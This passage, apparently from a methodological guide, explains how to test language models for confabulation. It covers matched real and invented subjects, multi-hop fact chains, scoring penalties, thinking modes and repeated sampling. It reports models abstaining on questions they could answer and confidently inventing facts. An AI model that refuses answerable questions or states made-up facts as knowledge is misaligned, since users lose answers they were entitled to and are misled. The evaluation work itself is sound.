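Similarly, in PhantomBench, the models that hallucinated least about invented subjects, including Llama 3.1 8B, tended to abstain more on real ones.

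Some researchers still don't compare how often models refuse unanswerable questions with how often they refuse answerable ones. SelfAware includes more than two answerable questions for every unanswerable one, but *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports only the refusal rate on the unanswerable ones. A model could score well on that measure either through good judgment or because it is generally reluctant to answer.

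To measure excessive caution, the answerable questions need to be about facts that the model has already shown it can recall. Otherwise, the model may abstain because it doesn't know the answer. Meng and colleagues call all 312 of Qwen3-8B's abstentions on answerable questions unnecessary, but the model probably didn't know some of those answers, since it was right only 54 percent of the time when it did answer.

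### Making matched pairs

The best way to remove differences in style is to ask the same question twice and change only the subject. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) paired "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" with the same question about an invented novel, "Starlight Reverie". They reported how often the model abstained on questions about real and invented subjects.

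They also compared a model's internal activity on questions that called for abstention with its activity on questions it could answer, and used the difference to make the model abstain more or less. This worked better when the difference came from matched pairs than when the two groups of questions came from separate datasets, probably because the separate datasets also differed in other ways.

Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable versions of math and science questions by deleting the background information before the final question. The final question stays the same, but the unanswerable version is shorter, so length is a clue to which version can be answered.

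Swapping names can leave a clue as well. *Pride and Prejudice* is so famous that a model could do well by answering only about famous books. The real subjects should therefore include some obscure ones that the model knows. A tester can make the pairs as follows:

1. Ask the model about real subjects in several wordings, telling it to guess if unsure. Keep the facts that it gets right every time. If it could abstain at this stage, the tester would drop the very facts on which it is too cautious.
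2. Write a new question that states what kind of subject it is, without giving away the answer.
3. Invent a subject of the same kind, following the same rules for names as when measuring the guess floor, and keep the name about as long as the real one.
4. Search for the invented subject on the web and in at least one large text collection, including other spellings and relevant languages.
5. Ask the two questions in separate conversations, with the same instructions and permission to abstain.

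For example, Elin Wägner was a Swedish novelist who is not widely known outside Sweden. If the model reliably gives her birth year as 1882, the tester could use this pair:

- "In what year was the Swedish novelist Elin Wägner born?"
- "In what year was the Swedish novelist Hedvig Tornmark born?"

Hedvig Tornmark is an invented name. If the searches found a writer with that name, the tester would choose a different one. Both questions include the word "novelist" so that the model can't use it to tell which novelist is real.

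| Wägner | Tornmark | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "1882" | "I don't know" | The model distinguished the known subject from the unknown one |
| "1882" | "1879" | It recalled one year and confabulated the other |
| "I don't know" | "I don't know" | It was too cautious about a fact it could recall |
| "I don't know" | "1879" | It abstained on the wrong question |

One pair is weak evidence, because a model may decline to answer a question once and answer it the next time. Over a few hundred pairs, a model that can tell what it knows will abstain much more often on the invented subjects than on the real ones.

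Before running the full test, the tester should repeat Meng and colleagues' check by training a classifier on some pairs and testing whether it can separate the real and invented questions in others. With 200 questions of each kind in the test pairs, chance alone would usually give an AUROC between about 0.44 and 0.56. A higher value means that the names themselves differ in some regular way. For example, many of the real Swedish names may contain letters such as "ä" while few of the invented ones do, in which case the tester can add such letters to the invented names. People who don't know which names are real should also rate how natural and specific each name sounds, as raters did for PhantomBench.

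The results for real subjects need a separate check for the effect of fame. If the model answers questions about the famous novelists but abstains on obscure ones whose birth years it gave correctly in the first step, whether it answers may depend on how familiar the name is rather than on whether it can recall the fact.

Invented names can also become unusable if they leak into training data. A later model could train on a page that lists Hedvig Tornmark as fictional, and then correctly recall that she never existed.

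## Questions that chain several facts together

The physicist Richard Feynman's doctoral adviser was John Wheeler, and Wheeler's was Karl Herzfeld. The question "Who was the doctoral adviser of Richard Feynman's doctoral adviser?" therefore chains two facts together. A model can answer it by recalling both facts and combining them. Asking for Herzfeld's birth year (1892) without naming him adds a third fact.

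A chained question tests whether a model can combine facts as well as recall them. A model that can't say who advised Richard Feynman's doctoral adviser may lack one of the two facts, or it may have both and fail to combine them. To find out which, the tester has to ask about each fact separately: "Who was Richard Feynman's doctoral adviser?" and "Who was John Wheeler's doctoral adviser?" The second question has to name Wheeler, because otherwise a model that can't recall who advised Feynman would fail both.

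*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) shows that a model can fail a chained question even when it has stored each fact in the chain. Three small models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, answered nearly every individual link in 20 chains correctly, but only 11 to 14 of the full chains, depending on the model and wording. They typically stopped halfway, answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. A tester who saw only that answer might wrongly conclude that the model had not stored the capital of Denmark.

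### From a missing link to a confabulated answer

Chained questions can reveal confabulation. Suppose a model is asked who advised Feynman's doctoral adviser, and it can't recall that Feynman's adviser was Wheeler. It then can't work out that the answer is Herzfeld, and there are so many physicists that a guess would probably be wrong. If the model still states a name as fact, it is confabulating, because it has neither recalled the answer nor soundly inferred it. The question involves only real people, so the model can't recognize it as a test from an odd-looking name, as it might with a question about an invented novelist.

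The argument depends on four conditions, any of which can fail: the link is inaccessible, no shortcut connects the start of the chain to its end, there are many possible answers, and the model was free to abstain.

A model may fail to recall a link when asked about it alone, yet recall it while answering the chain. Calderon and colleagues' model could not name the famous band that first played at the Boardwalk. If a chain asked which brothers were in that band, the word "brothers" might prompt the model to recall Oasis. The answer "the Gallaghers" would then come from stored facts, and it would be wrong to count it as confabulation. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar recovery, in which a model invented a date when asked a chain directly but found the right intermediate fact and the right answer once the prompt laid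 out the steps.

Shortcuts are harder to rule out. A model may have stored that Herzfeld was Feynman's "academic grandfather" without having stored who came between them, so it can answer by recalling a single fact. A model can also rely on a mere association. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the games, but a model could answer "the United States" just because it associates her with that country. That answer would still be a confabulation, since her nationality is no evidence about the Olympics, but it would look like knowledge because it is right.

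When a question has few possible answers, a model can more easily infer the right one without knowing the facts in the chain. One example is "In which century was the doctoral adviser of Feynman's doctoral adviser born?" Feynman was born in 1918, so a model that knows neither adviser (Wheeler and Herzfeld) can reasonably infer the nineteenth, and can answer correctly and confidently without making anything up. Asking for the second adviser's name avoids this problem, while asking for his birth year only reduces it, because Feynman's dates narrow the year to a few decades.

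Madhwal and colleagues' prompt for direct answers discourages abstention by telling the model to "Always return your best single answer even if uncertain." A model that names a physicist under that instruction is only following the prompt. The instruction suited their study, which compared a model's answers under different prompts, but it would make a count of confabulations unreliable.

### The compositionality gap

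Early research on chains looked at the opposite case, in which a model knows every link but gets the chain wrong. Ofir Press and colleagues documented this in OpenAI's GPT-3 models in 2022, using questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and called it the *compositionality gap*. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes the gap as the fraction of two-link questions where a model can answer each link separately but fails to combine them. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirmed the gap in newer models, and *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports that models got both links right but the whole question wrong in up to 18 percent of cases.

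Any figure for how often a model fails to combine facts it has stored should state its denominator. If a model has stored both facts needed for 60 of 100 questions and gets 24 of those 60 wrong, those failures are 24 percent of all the questions, or 40 percent of the ones it had the facts to answer.

The size of the gap also depends on what counts as knowing a link, because a model may answer a question correctly once and fail the next time. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) use 390 questions about the dates and order of events. They score a chain only if the model answers every link consistently across several wordings and also answers each link in the form the chain uses. Of the chains whose links the model answered in that form, 15 to 44 percent failed the consistency check, depending on the model.

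Adding the check on wording lowered the measured failure rate by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, so unstable links explain part of the gap. Three models gave stable answers to nearly the same share of link questions, 88 to 90 percent, but failed on 0, 12 and 47 percent of the two-link chains that passed the check. Each failure rate comes from 25 chains or fewer, but the differences are large enough to suggest that models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in how well they combine it.

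### Removing the shortcuts

Shortcuts hide part of the gap by letting a model answer a chained question correctly without combining facts. Yang and colleagues checked Press and colleagues' celebrity questions against Dolma, the public text collection. For 85 percent of the questions, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document. This was true of all 468 questions that asked for the capital of a celebrity's country of birth. A shared document means that a tester can't rule out a shortcut, though it doesn't show that the model took one.

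Yang and colleagues then built a set of 7,232 chains called SOCRATES. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only chains whose subject and answer never appeared together. They also repeated each question without the subject, for example by replacing "Scarlett Johansson" with "the person" in the question about the Olympics. If a model got both versions right, they left that chain out of its score. This probably removes some answers the model reached by combining facts, so the scores may be slightly too low.

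The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so any combining of facts took place inside the network. On questions where the model knew each separate fact, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 8.4 percent right and OpenAI's GPT-4o got 7.6 percent. A comparable test without the precautions gave rates about three times as high, averaged over several models.

But the scores varied sharply with the type of middle fact. The two models got 83 and 85 percent right when it was a country, as in "the national anthem of the country where this university is located", but only 7 and 6 percent when it was a year. The overall scores are low mostly because about 96 percent of the chains in SOCRATES go through a year, while only 166 chains go through a country. When allowed to think, GPT-4o got 92.8 percent right.

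Even the 4.8 billion documents only approximate these models' training data. Yang and colleagues had all the training text for the open model OLMo 7B, in order, so they could be certain that subject and answer had never appeared together. They followed 110 chains whose links the model knew at some point in training. The model got only 13 of the chains right at any point, and in 12 of those it learned the links before the chain. Small models can therefore combine facts they learned separately, but they rarely do.

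Models can also use shortcuts to answer a chained question correctly when they lack one of its facts. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) gave models documents containing the facts they needed, then removed the document for the first link. It also asked about that link separately, with no documents, to check whether the model already knew it. When the model didn't, removing the document lowered accuracy on two-link questions but less on longer ones, and models with extra training on the task even did better on some four-link questions. A correct answer to a question with many links is therefore weak evidence that the model had every fact.

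### Teaching a model invented links

Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem of unseen training text by inventing the facts. Each of their 693 sets had three names: a person, that person's spouse, and the city where the spouse was born. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 8B, on both facts in every set, with each fact worded 30 ways. For 450 of the sets, the training also included a question that combined the two facts ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), to teach the models how to answer such questions. They used the other 243 sets for testing.

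The models recalled the separate facts perfectly and usually answered the new chains correctly if they could write out the steps. Without writing them out, they did no better than chance.

The order in which a network stores facts does not seem to fully explain these failures. A network processes information in layers, from first to last, so if it stores Russ's marriage in a later layer than Hay's birthplace, it identifies Hay too late to look up where she was born. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, they would be in the right order about half the time, and the models would get about half the chains right. Balesni and colleagues also forced one model to store the facts in the right order, and it still failed.

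Models did better than chance when the two facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and also when only one of the facts was invented. For example, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the invented fact that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked questions that also required a real fact about Scala from its original training. The model recalled the invented facts over 99 percent of the time and the real ones about 65 percent of the time, and it correctly answered about 20 percent of the questions that combined them without writing out its reasoning first. It could not have learned a shortcut from Nadia to the answer, because nobody had written about her before the experiment.

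Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer a possible explanation for why a real link helps so much, based on small models trained on artificial facts. These models could use a fact as the second link of a new chain if they had seen it as the second link of another chain, but always failed if they had seen it only by itself. The early layers correctly identified the middle item, but the later layers had learned only to output an answer that was already there, not to look up something new about that item. If large models work the same way, they may handle countries better than years because ordinary text so often combines facts about countries, though neither study tested this.

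*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) found a similar failure with a set of 100,000 people. A model could name a person's friend and, when asked separately, give that friend's birthday. But it almost always failed when asked for the birthday of the person's friend in a single question, if that person had been held out of its training on chains. A wrong answer to a chained question is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks one of the facts.

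### What newer models can do without thinking

More recent models are much better at this. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested chains such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The answer to a longer one is the state flower of the US state whose number in the order of joining the union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, and the state flower of Nebraska, the 37th state, is goldenrod.

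Greenblatt chose unrelated facts to make shortcuts unlikely, and kept the accuracy a model could reach by guessing below 5 percent. The models had to answer immediately, with no other text.

| Model | Two links | Three links |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On questions with four links, every model scored at or near chance. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers contain no information about the answer, but they let the model do more computation before it replies. Without the added numbers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 percent on two links and 18 percent on three.

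The Gemini results are less certain than the others because Gemini's thinking can't be switched off. Greenblatt used a workaround and marked any reply with visible thinking as wrong, but still estimated a slightly under 10 percent chance that hidden thinking had greatly inflated the scores. The check on single links also used a different model, Claude Opus 4.5, which got 99.7 percent of them right. Gemini could therefore have failed some questions because it didn't know one of the facts, though the facts are well known enough that it probably failed most of them because it couldn't combine the facts.

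With thinking on, Opus 4.5 got 96.8 percent of the chains right. Someone testing for confabulation has good reason to leave thinking on, because it removes most of the wrong answers that come from failing to combine known facts. The tester should then ask about the individual links with thinking on too, since it may help the model recall a link that it can't recall immediately. Thinking can also introduce false facts, which need separate scoring.

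### Supplying the links in the prompt

To test only whether a model can combine facts, a tester can put invented links in the prompt. For example, the prompt might state that Ilva Tornbeck's doctoral adviser was Pell Marrowby, and that Marrowby's was Oda Fennick, then ask who advised Tornbeck's adviser. The model needs no stored facts to answer, and it can't have stored a shortcut because the links are invented. Adding ten unrelated sets of links, as Balesni and colleagues did, stops the model from picking the only name left. A model that answers these questions reliably but fails on real chains whose links it knows can probably follow the question but has trouble combining stored facts.

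In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) used the same idea to measure how much familiar facts help a model reason about a text. They took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions for each. They made ten versions of each text with invented people, places, dates and numbers, using rules to keep the events in order and make the totals add up, so the questions required the same reasoning. The questions include calculations and comparisons of dates as well as chains of facts.

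All nine models did worse on the invented texts. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Across all the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 95.7 percent to 92.3 percent, making nearly 1.8 times as many errors. Every text contained the information needed, so stored knowledge must have helped with the real texts, even though no question required it.

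The models seldom just recited remembered answers to reasoning questions about invented texts. Only 1 to 3 percent of their wrong answers matched the answer from the real text. This does not show how often they recited answers about the real texts, where a recited answer is correct and looks the same as one worked out from the text.

Tighidet and colleagues also tried replacing only some of the details with invented ones. Accuracy fell as the share of invented details approached half, then partly recovered as the share approached 100 percent, probably because a model makes more mistakes when statements contradict what it has stored about real people and places. A tester should therefore invent every name in the chain rather than give a real person, such as Feynman, a false adviser.

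Models differ widely in how well they combine facts from a prompt. When Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table of all the possible facts for each link, and repeated the tables and the question, it correctly answered every two- and three-link chain and over 75 percent of four-link chains. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, invented facts about family relations, positions and numbers. It answered all the separate parts correctly in only 36 of 165 cases, and in 32 of those it still got the full question wrong. Testers therefore need to check each model's ability to combine facts.

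When the links are invented, the tester can also delete one and be sure that the model doesn't have it. *NeoQA* (2025) did this with made-up news articles and let models decline to answer. Models did best when all the relevant information was missing, and worst when the text contained the answer but not the person or thing linking it to the question. In the latter case, 70 to 91 percent of their errors were answers given as if nothing were missing. Some of these errors may come from failing to read the text carefully, because it contained a likely-looking answer. In a closed-book chain, the model would have to supply the answer from its weights.

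*HopRefusalBench* (2026) puts an unanswerable question inside a longer chain of questions to test whether models that search the web detect it. This also guarantees that the model lacks the answer, but a model may recognize an unanswerable question more easily than a gap in its own knowledge.

### A worked example with 200 chains

Suppose a tester writes 200 questions that each chain three facts together and ask for a name, and lets the model abstain. The model recalls each fact with probability 0.8. If it recalls each one independently, it knows all three with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. It would then know all three facts for about 102 questions and miss at least one for the other 98. Of those 98, it would miss one fact in about 77, two in about 19 and all three in about 2.

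The model answers 63 of the 98 broken chains confidently and abstains on the other 35. The provisional confabulation rate is therefore 64 percent, with a margin of error of about 9 points at 95 percent confidence.

Assuming that the links are independent is useful for planning the test, but it is seldom realistic. A model that knows who advised Feynman is more likely to know who advised Wheeler, because both men are famous. In the extreme case, the model would know either all the links in a chain or none, and only 40 chains would be broken. After testing the links, the tester should count the broken chains instead of relying on the formula.

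The 64 percent is provisional because some of the 98 chains may not really be broken, and the number of right answers can help show this. If guessing succeeds 2 percent of the time, about one of the 63 confident answers should be right by luck. If 19 are right, the model probably reached the other 18 by recalling a link in context or by using a shortcut.

Suppose follow-up questions show that, for ten of the 18 answers, the model recalled a link in the chain that it had missed when asked about it alone. The model had the facts it needed for those ten, so they don't belong in the test of broken chains. Removing them leaves 53 confident answers out of 88, or 60 percent. If the model had stored the other eight answers directly, such as who Feynman's academic grandfather was, removing them as well leaves 45 out of 80, or 56 percent.

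| Count | Broken chains | Confident answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chains with a link that failed alone | 98 | 63 | 64% |
| Without 10 whose missing link surfaced | 88 | 53 | 60% |
| Without 8 more answered from a stored shortcut | 80 | 45 | 56% |

If the eight shortcuts were only associations, like the one between Johansson and the United States, those answers would still be confabulations and the rate would stay at 60 percent. The tester often can't tell which kind of shortcut a model used, so reporting the range is better.

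Corrections can also raise the rate. If the model could have recalled the missing link in ten of the chains on which it abstained, it was too cautious on questions it could have answered. Removing those ten from the original count would leave 63 confident answers out of 88, or 72 percent. Checking right answers won't identify these cases, or cases where the model recalled a link but combined the facts wrongly.

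The 102 complete chains are needed to test whether a model can tell complete chains from broken ones. A model that confidently answers 95 percent of complete chains and 64 percent of broken ones can partly do this. A model that confidently answers 64 percent of both has the same confabulation rate but can't tell them apart.

### Asking for the links afterwards

Once the model has answered a chain, the tester can look for the missing link with three follow-ups, each in a new conversation:

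1. Ask about each link alone in several wordings, supplying the correct name from the previous link. Count a link as missing only if the model fails every time, and set aside chains with links that it recalls only sometimes.
2. List all the steps of the chain in one prompt and ask the model to complete them. A link that now appears was accessible after all.
3. State the missing link and ask the chain again: "Richard Feynman's doctoral adviser was John Wheeler. Who was the doctoral adviser of Feynman's doctoral adviser?" If the model now answers "Karl Herzfeld", the missing link was probably what stopped it before.

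None of these can prove how the model reached its original answer. The model may recall a linking fact when the prompt lists the steps, even if it didn't recall that fact for the original question, which gave less help. It may also have stored a linking fact that it never states, since another wording might bring it out.

Asking the model to explain itself in the same conversation is weaker still. Suppose it answers the Feynman question with "Niels Bohr", and the tester then asks who the adviser in between was. Wheeler worked with Bohr as a young man, so the model could produce "John Wheeler" by looking for someone who connects Feynman to its first answer. Wheeler would be the right answer to the second question, but the model need not have used that fact to reach "Bohr".

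Asking a model "Are you sure?" also often fails to expose a wrong answer. Madhwal and colleagues compared it with a consistency check, which tests whether a model gives the same answer when asked a chained question directly and step by step. On one set of questions, "Are you sure?" caught 37 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers, while the consistency check caught 90 percent. But the check can't catch an error that the model makes both ways. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 often made such errors on another set, where "Are you sure?" worked better. A disagreement also doesn't show which answer is right, and both answers were wrong in 67 percent of the frontier-model disagreements that the researchers examined by hand.

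A confident wrong answer to a link question can be more informative than an abstention. Suppose a model says that Feynman's adviser was Hans Bethe, who in fact worked with him later, and that the adviser of Feynman's adviser was Arnold Sommerfeld. Sommerfeld did advise Bethe, so the model combined the facts correctly and only the link is wrong. If the model learned that link from a mistaken text, "Sommerfeld" is a sound inference from a false fact, not a confabulation. If it made the link up, the confabulation is in the link rather than in the final answer. The tester should therefore count such chains separately and check whether the model names Bethe every time.

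## Running the test and scoring the answers

The same model can get very different scores on the same questions, depending on the settings and the scoring rule. Published results should therefore include both.

### Tools, fallbacks and permission to abstain

The tester first turns off search and every other tool so that the model can't look up answers such as Elin Wägner's birth year. This is easiest through a developer interface, because a chat app may add search results or notes from earlier conversations without making it obvious.

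The tester should also check which model is answering. Some services pass a question to another model when a safety filter flags it. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, about 8 percent of tasks went to Claude Opus 4.8 for this reason. These were mostly scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that without this fallback, a flagged question got an outright refusal, which testers could score as a failure.

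Neither outcome is good evidence of what Fable 5 has stored. The fallback answer comes from another model's weights, and a safety refusal is not an abstention, because the model isn't declining for lack of knowledge. It is better to leave these questions out of the score and report how many there were.

The next setting is whether the model may say "I don't know". The instructions for AA-Omniscience ask for just the answer, but add that if the model doesn't know, "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Other tests require a best guess every time. A tester should run both versions if resources allow. Forced guesses show which answers the model can produce, and letting it abstain shows whether it declines the questions it can't answer correctly.

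### Why a scoring rule can encourage guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 10 percent chance of guessing Wägner's birth year, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing raises the expected score however small the chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models that know the same facts, and the one that always guesses when unsure scores higher than the one that says "I don't know".

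Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a grading scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with made-up details. The researchers argue that this scoring is one reason later models still confidently make things up, because developers try to do well on such benchmarks.

That argument is about how developers train models. A finished model won't guess any less because a grader quietly subtracts points afterwards, so the tester has to state the penalty in the prompt. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and an abstention earns 0. A model that is right with probability p can expect this from answering:

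p − (1 − p)k

This is above zero when

p > k / (1 + k)

With a penalty of 1 point, answering pays above 50 percent confidence. With a penalty of 3 it pays above 75 percent, and with 9, above 90 percent. Kalai and colleagues start from the other end: they choose a confidence threshold t and set the penalty at t/(1 − t). (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 percent, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of 67 percent.)

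"Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends that benchmarks state the confidence threshold for answering in their instructions, as some school exams have done. Otherwise, a heavy penalty for wrong answers will favor models that abstain when unsure, and a light one will favor models that guess, though the instructions didn't tell them which penalty applied.

Stating the threshold also lets testers check whether a model follows it. Suppose a model answers 150 of 200 questions when the threshold is 50 percent and 148 when it is 90 percent, and 100 of those 148 answers are right. The model has practically ignored the change in threshold. If it had judged its confidence well, it would have dropped the doubtful answers, and at least nine in ten of the rest would have been right.

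AA-Omniscience takes off one point for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50 percent confident. But the prompt doesn't give the size of the penalty, and a model that is 60 percent sure might reasonably read the wording as a reason to abstain. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the first round of tests. Jackson and colleagues note that no model came close to this, since even the one that abstained most attempted 42 percent of the questions. They suggest that a future version could cut the penalty to half a point, which would lower the break-even confidence to 33 percent.

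### Thinking on or off

*Thinking to Recall* found that thinking helps models answer even questions with nothing to work out, such as when Wägner was born. The researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, all of which can run with thinking on or off. They used the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

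Each model answered every question 100 times in both modes, and the answers were scored by *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both question sets. The gap between the modes often grew as k increased, and thinking nearly doubled the score for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. The weaker models gained the most, perhaps because they are worse at recalling stored knowledge without help.

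A high pass@k means that the model can produce the right answer, though a user might not see it. When k is large, a model can also pass by guessing. A model that had only narrowed a founding year down to 30 equally likely years would hit the right one at least once in 100 tries about 97 percent of the time. Guessing matters less for EntityQuestions, where the answers are authors, spouses, record labels and companies.

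The gains from thinking don't seem to come from breaking hard questions into steps. About 90 percent of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only one fact. The researchers found no sign that thinking helped more on questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps, but there were too few of these questions to rule out a difference.

#### Filler text

To find out why thinking helped, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. With this filler, a single answer to a SimpleQA Verified question was right 26.2 percent of the time, up from 20.6 percent with thinking off. For EntityQuestions, the figure rose from 45.7 to 55.4 percent.

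Part of that rise could have come from thinking mode itself, if the model had trained mostly with thinking on. So the researchers also tried a single "Let me think." in thinking mode. The model scored lower with this than with the long filler, so the extra length must have helped. Like the numbers that Greenblatt added after questions, the filler gives the model more computation before it answers.

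One of their example questions is when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington. With thinking off, the model said 2019. With thinking on, it gave the right year, 2018, although its thinking only restated the question and planned a search it couldn't run. It also answered correctly with the long filler. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of filler increased with length up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

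#### Related facts

Filler never worked as well as real thinking, so the researchers examined the content of the model's thinking. They had another model list the facts in each piece of thinking, then removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the remaining facts either as extra context with thinking off or in place of its own thinking. Both ways, it did considerably better than with filler of similar length. On EntityQuestions, using the facts in place of thinking worked as well as full thinking.

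For example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra, the correct answer. With thinking off again, it answered correctly when given that list with the tenth king removed, but named the seventh king when given filler of the same length instead.

The recalled facts seem to matter most for answers that the model reaches only some of the time. With full thinking, single-answer accuracy was 27.9 percent on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9 percent on EntityQuestions, after the researchers left out a few questions. With filler alone, it was 26.2 and 55.4 percent. The advantage of real thinking over filler is clearer when the model makes many attempts.

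#### False facts in the thinking

A model can also invent facts while it thinks. The researchers used a model with web search to check the facts in all 100 reasoning traces for each question. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4 percent of the final answers were right when all the facts in the trace were true, and 26.4 percent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent.

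Much of that gap could arise because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared thinking with and without false facts on the same question. They still found fewer right answers after false facts, but the difference was much smaller. Some of it may be noise, since they included questions with as few as 10 samples of each kind of thinking. They also didn't insert any false facts themselves, so they can't show that the false facts caused the wrong answers; something else may have caused both.

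Keeping only the thinking that included factual claims and no false ones would have raised accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 percent on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 percent on EntityQuestions. A closed-book test can't use this method because checking the claims requires a search, but the result suggests training models to produce this kind of thinking.

#### Why both settings are needed

Thinking doesn't help every model. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, and accuracy was higher with thinking in 18 of them. Accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points on average, but the changes ranged from a loss of 11 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Li believes the losses came largely from models abstaining more often when thinking. Thinking helped most with moderately obscure facts and didn't help with the most obscure ones, as one would expect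 if it helps a model find stored facts but can't supply missing ones.

Calderon and colleagues turned thinking off to limit inference, but this also stops a model from recalling some facts it has stored, so the test will count those facts as missing. With thinking on, the test will count some inferences as recall. Testers should therefore run the test both ways and report both scores.

The answers that change are worth reading one by one. If the model gives Wägner's birth year only with thinking on, and the thinking text shows it subtracting her age at death from the year she died, the answer is an inference. If the text only lists her novels, the model more likely recalled the year. But the text isn't a complete record of how the model reached its answer, as the Pennington example shows.

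### Asking the same question several times

A question has to be asked more than once to show whether the model repeats its answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which is strong evidence that it made them up, because a model that had stored a date, even a wrong one, would probably have repeated it.

Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a detector in 2024. Their method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. A simple version of the measure is

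H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If a model says "1879" ten times out of ten, H is 0. If it gives five different years twice each, H is about 2.3 bits. Grouping by meaning matters because "1879" and "She was born in 1879" are the same answer.

To see this variation, the tester has to leave some randomness in the model's choice of words, using a setting called *temperature*. At a temperature of zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, so it will usually repeat even an invented answer. *Thinking to Recall* used a temperature of 1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Li asked each question at zero, which is suitable for comparing scores but not for finding unstable answers.

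A wrong answer that stays the same across samples may be a learned error or just a default guess. A model with no information about a Swedish novelist might say "Stockholm" 60 percent of the time. It would then give that answer five times in a row about 8 percent of the time, and ten times in a row about 0.6 percent of the time. Ten samples are therefore much more reliable than five, but they still can't expose a guess that the model makes nearly every time. Asking the same question about invented Swedish novelists can help identify such a guess. If the model says "Stockholm" just as often for them, the answer is probably a default.

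#### When related models make the same mistake

Asking a second model is another possible check. If both give the same wrong year, they may have been trained on the same faulty source, or the second model may not be independent of the first. Li took 400 questions about rare facts and, for each pair of models, looked at the questions both had answered wrongly. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56 percent of these questions. Li estimates that models with the same underlying weights typically give the same wrong answer to 30 to 55 percent. For pairs of models from different companies, the median was zero.

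When closely related models give the same wrong answer, their agreement is poor evidence that the error comes from a source text. They may have learned it from the same page, or they may share an arbitrary tendency to answer with one year rather than another. A tester who looks for faulty answer keys by checking where several models agree should therefore count each family of models once.

Models from different companies can be related too, if one was trained on text that another generated. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shared 36 to 50 percent of its wrong answers with each of four models from other companies, and Li suspects this kind of training is the cause. Li's comparisons between successive models in the same family use only 7 to 71 questions each, so they can suggest a relationship but not prove one.

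#### How many samples to take

How many times to ask each question depends on the purpose of the test. For an average score, once can be enough if there are thousands of questions. Artificial Analysis asks each AA-Omniscience question once, because the overall scores of a sample of models barely changed over ten repeat runs. Individual answers may still have changed between runs, since gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. To decide whether a model made up a particular answer, the tester needs to ask that question repeatedly.

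### Grading the answers

Jackson and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade answers as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. They chose it because its grades matched human graders' more closely than those of three other models did.

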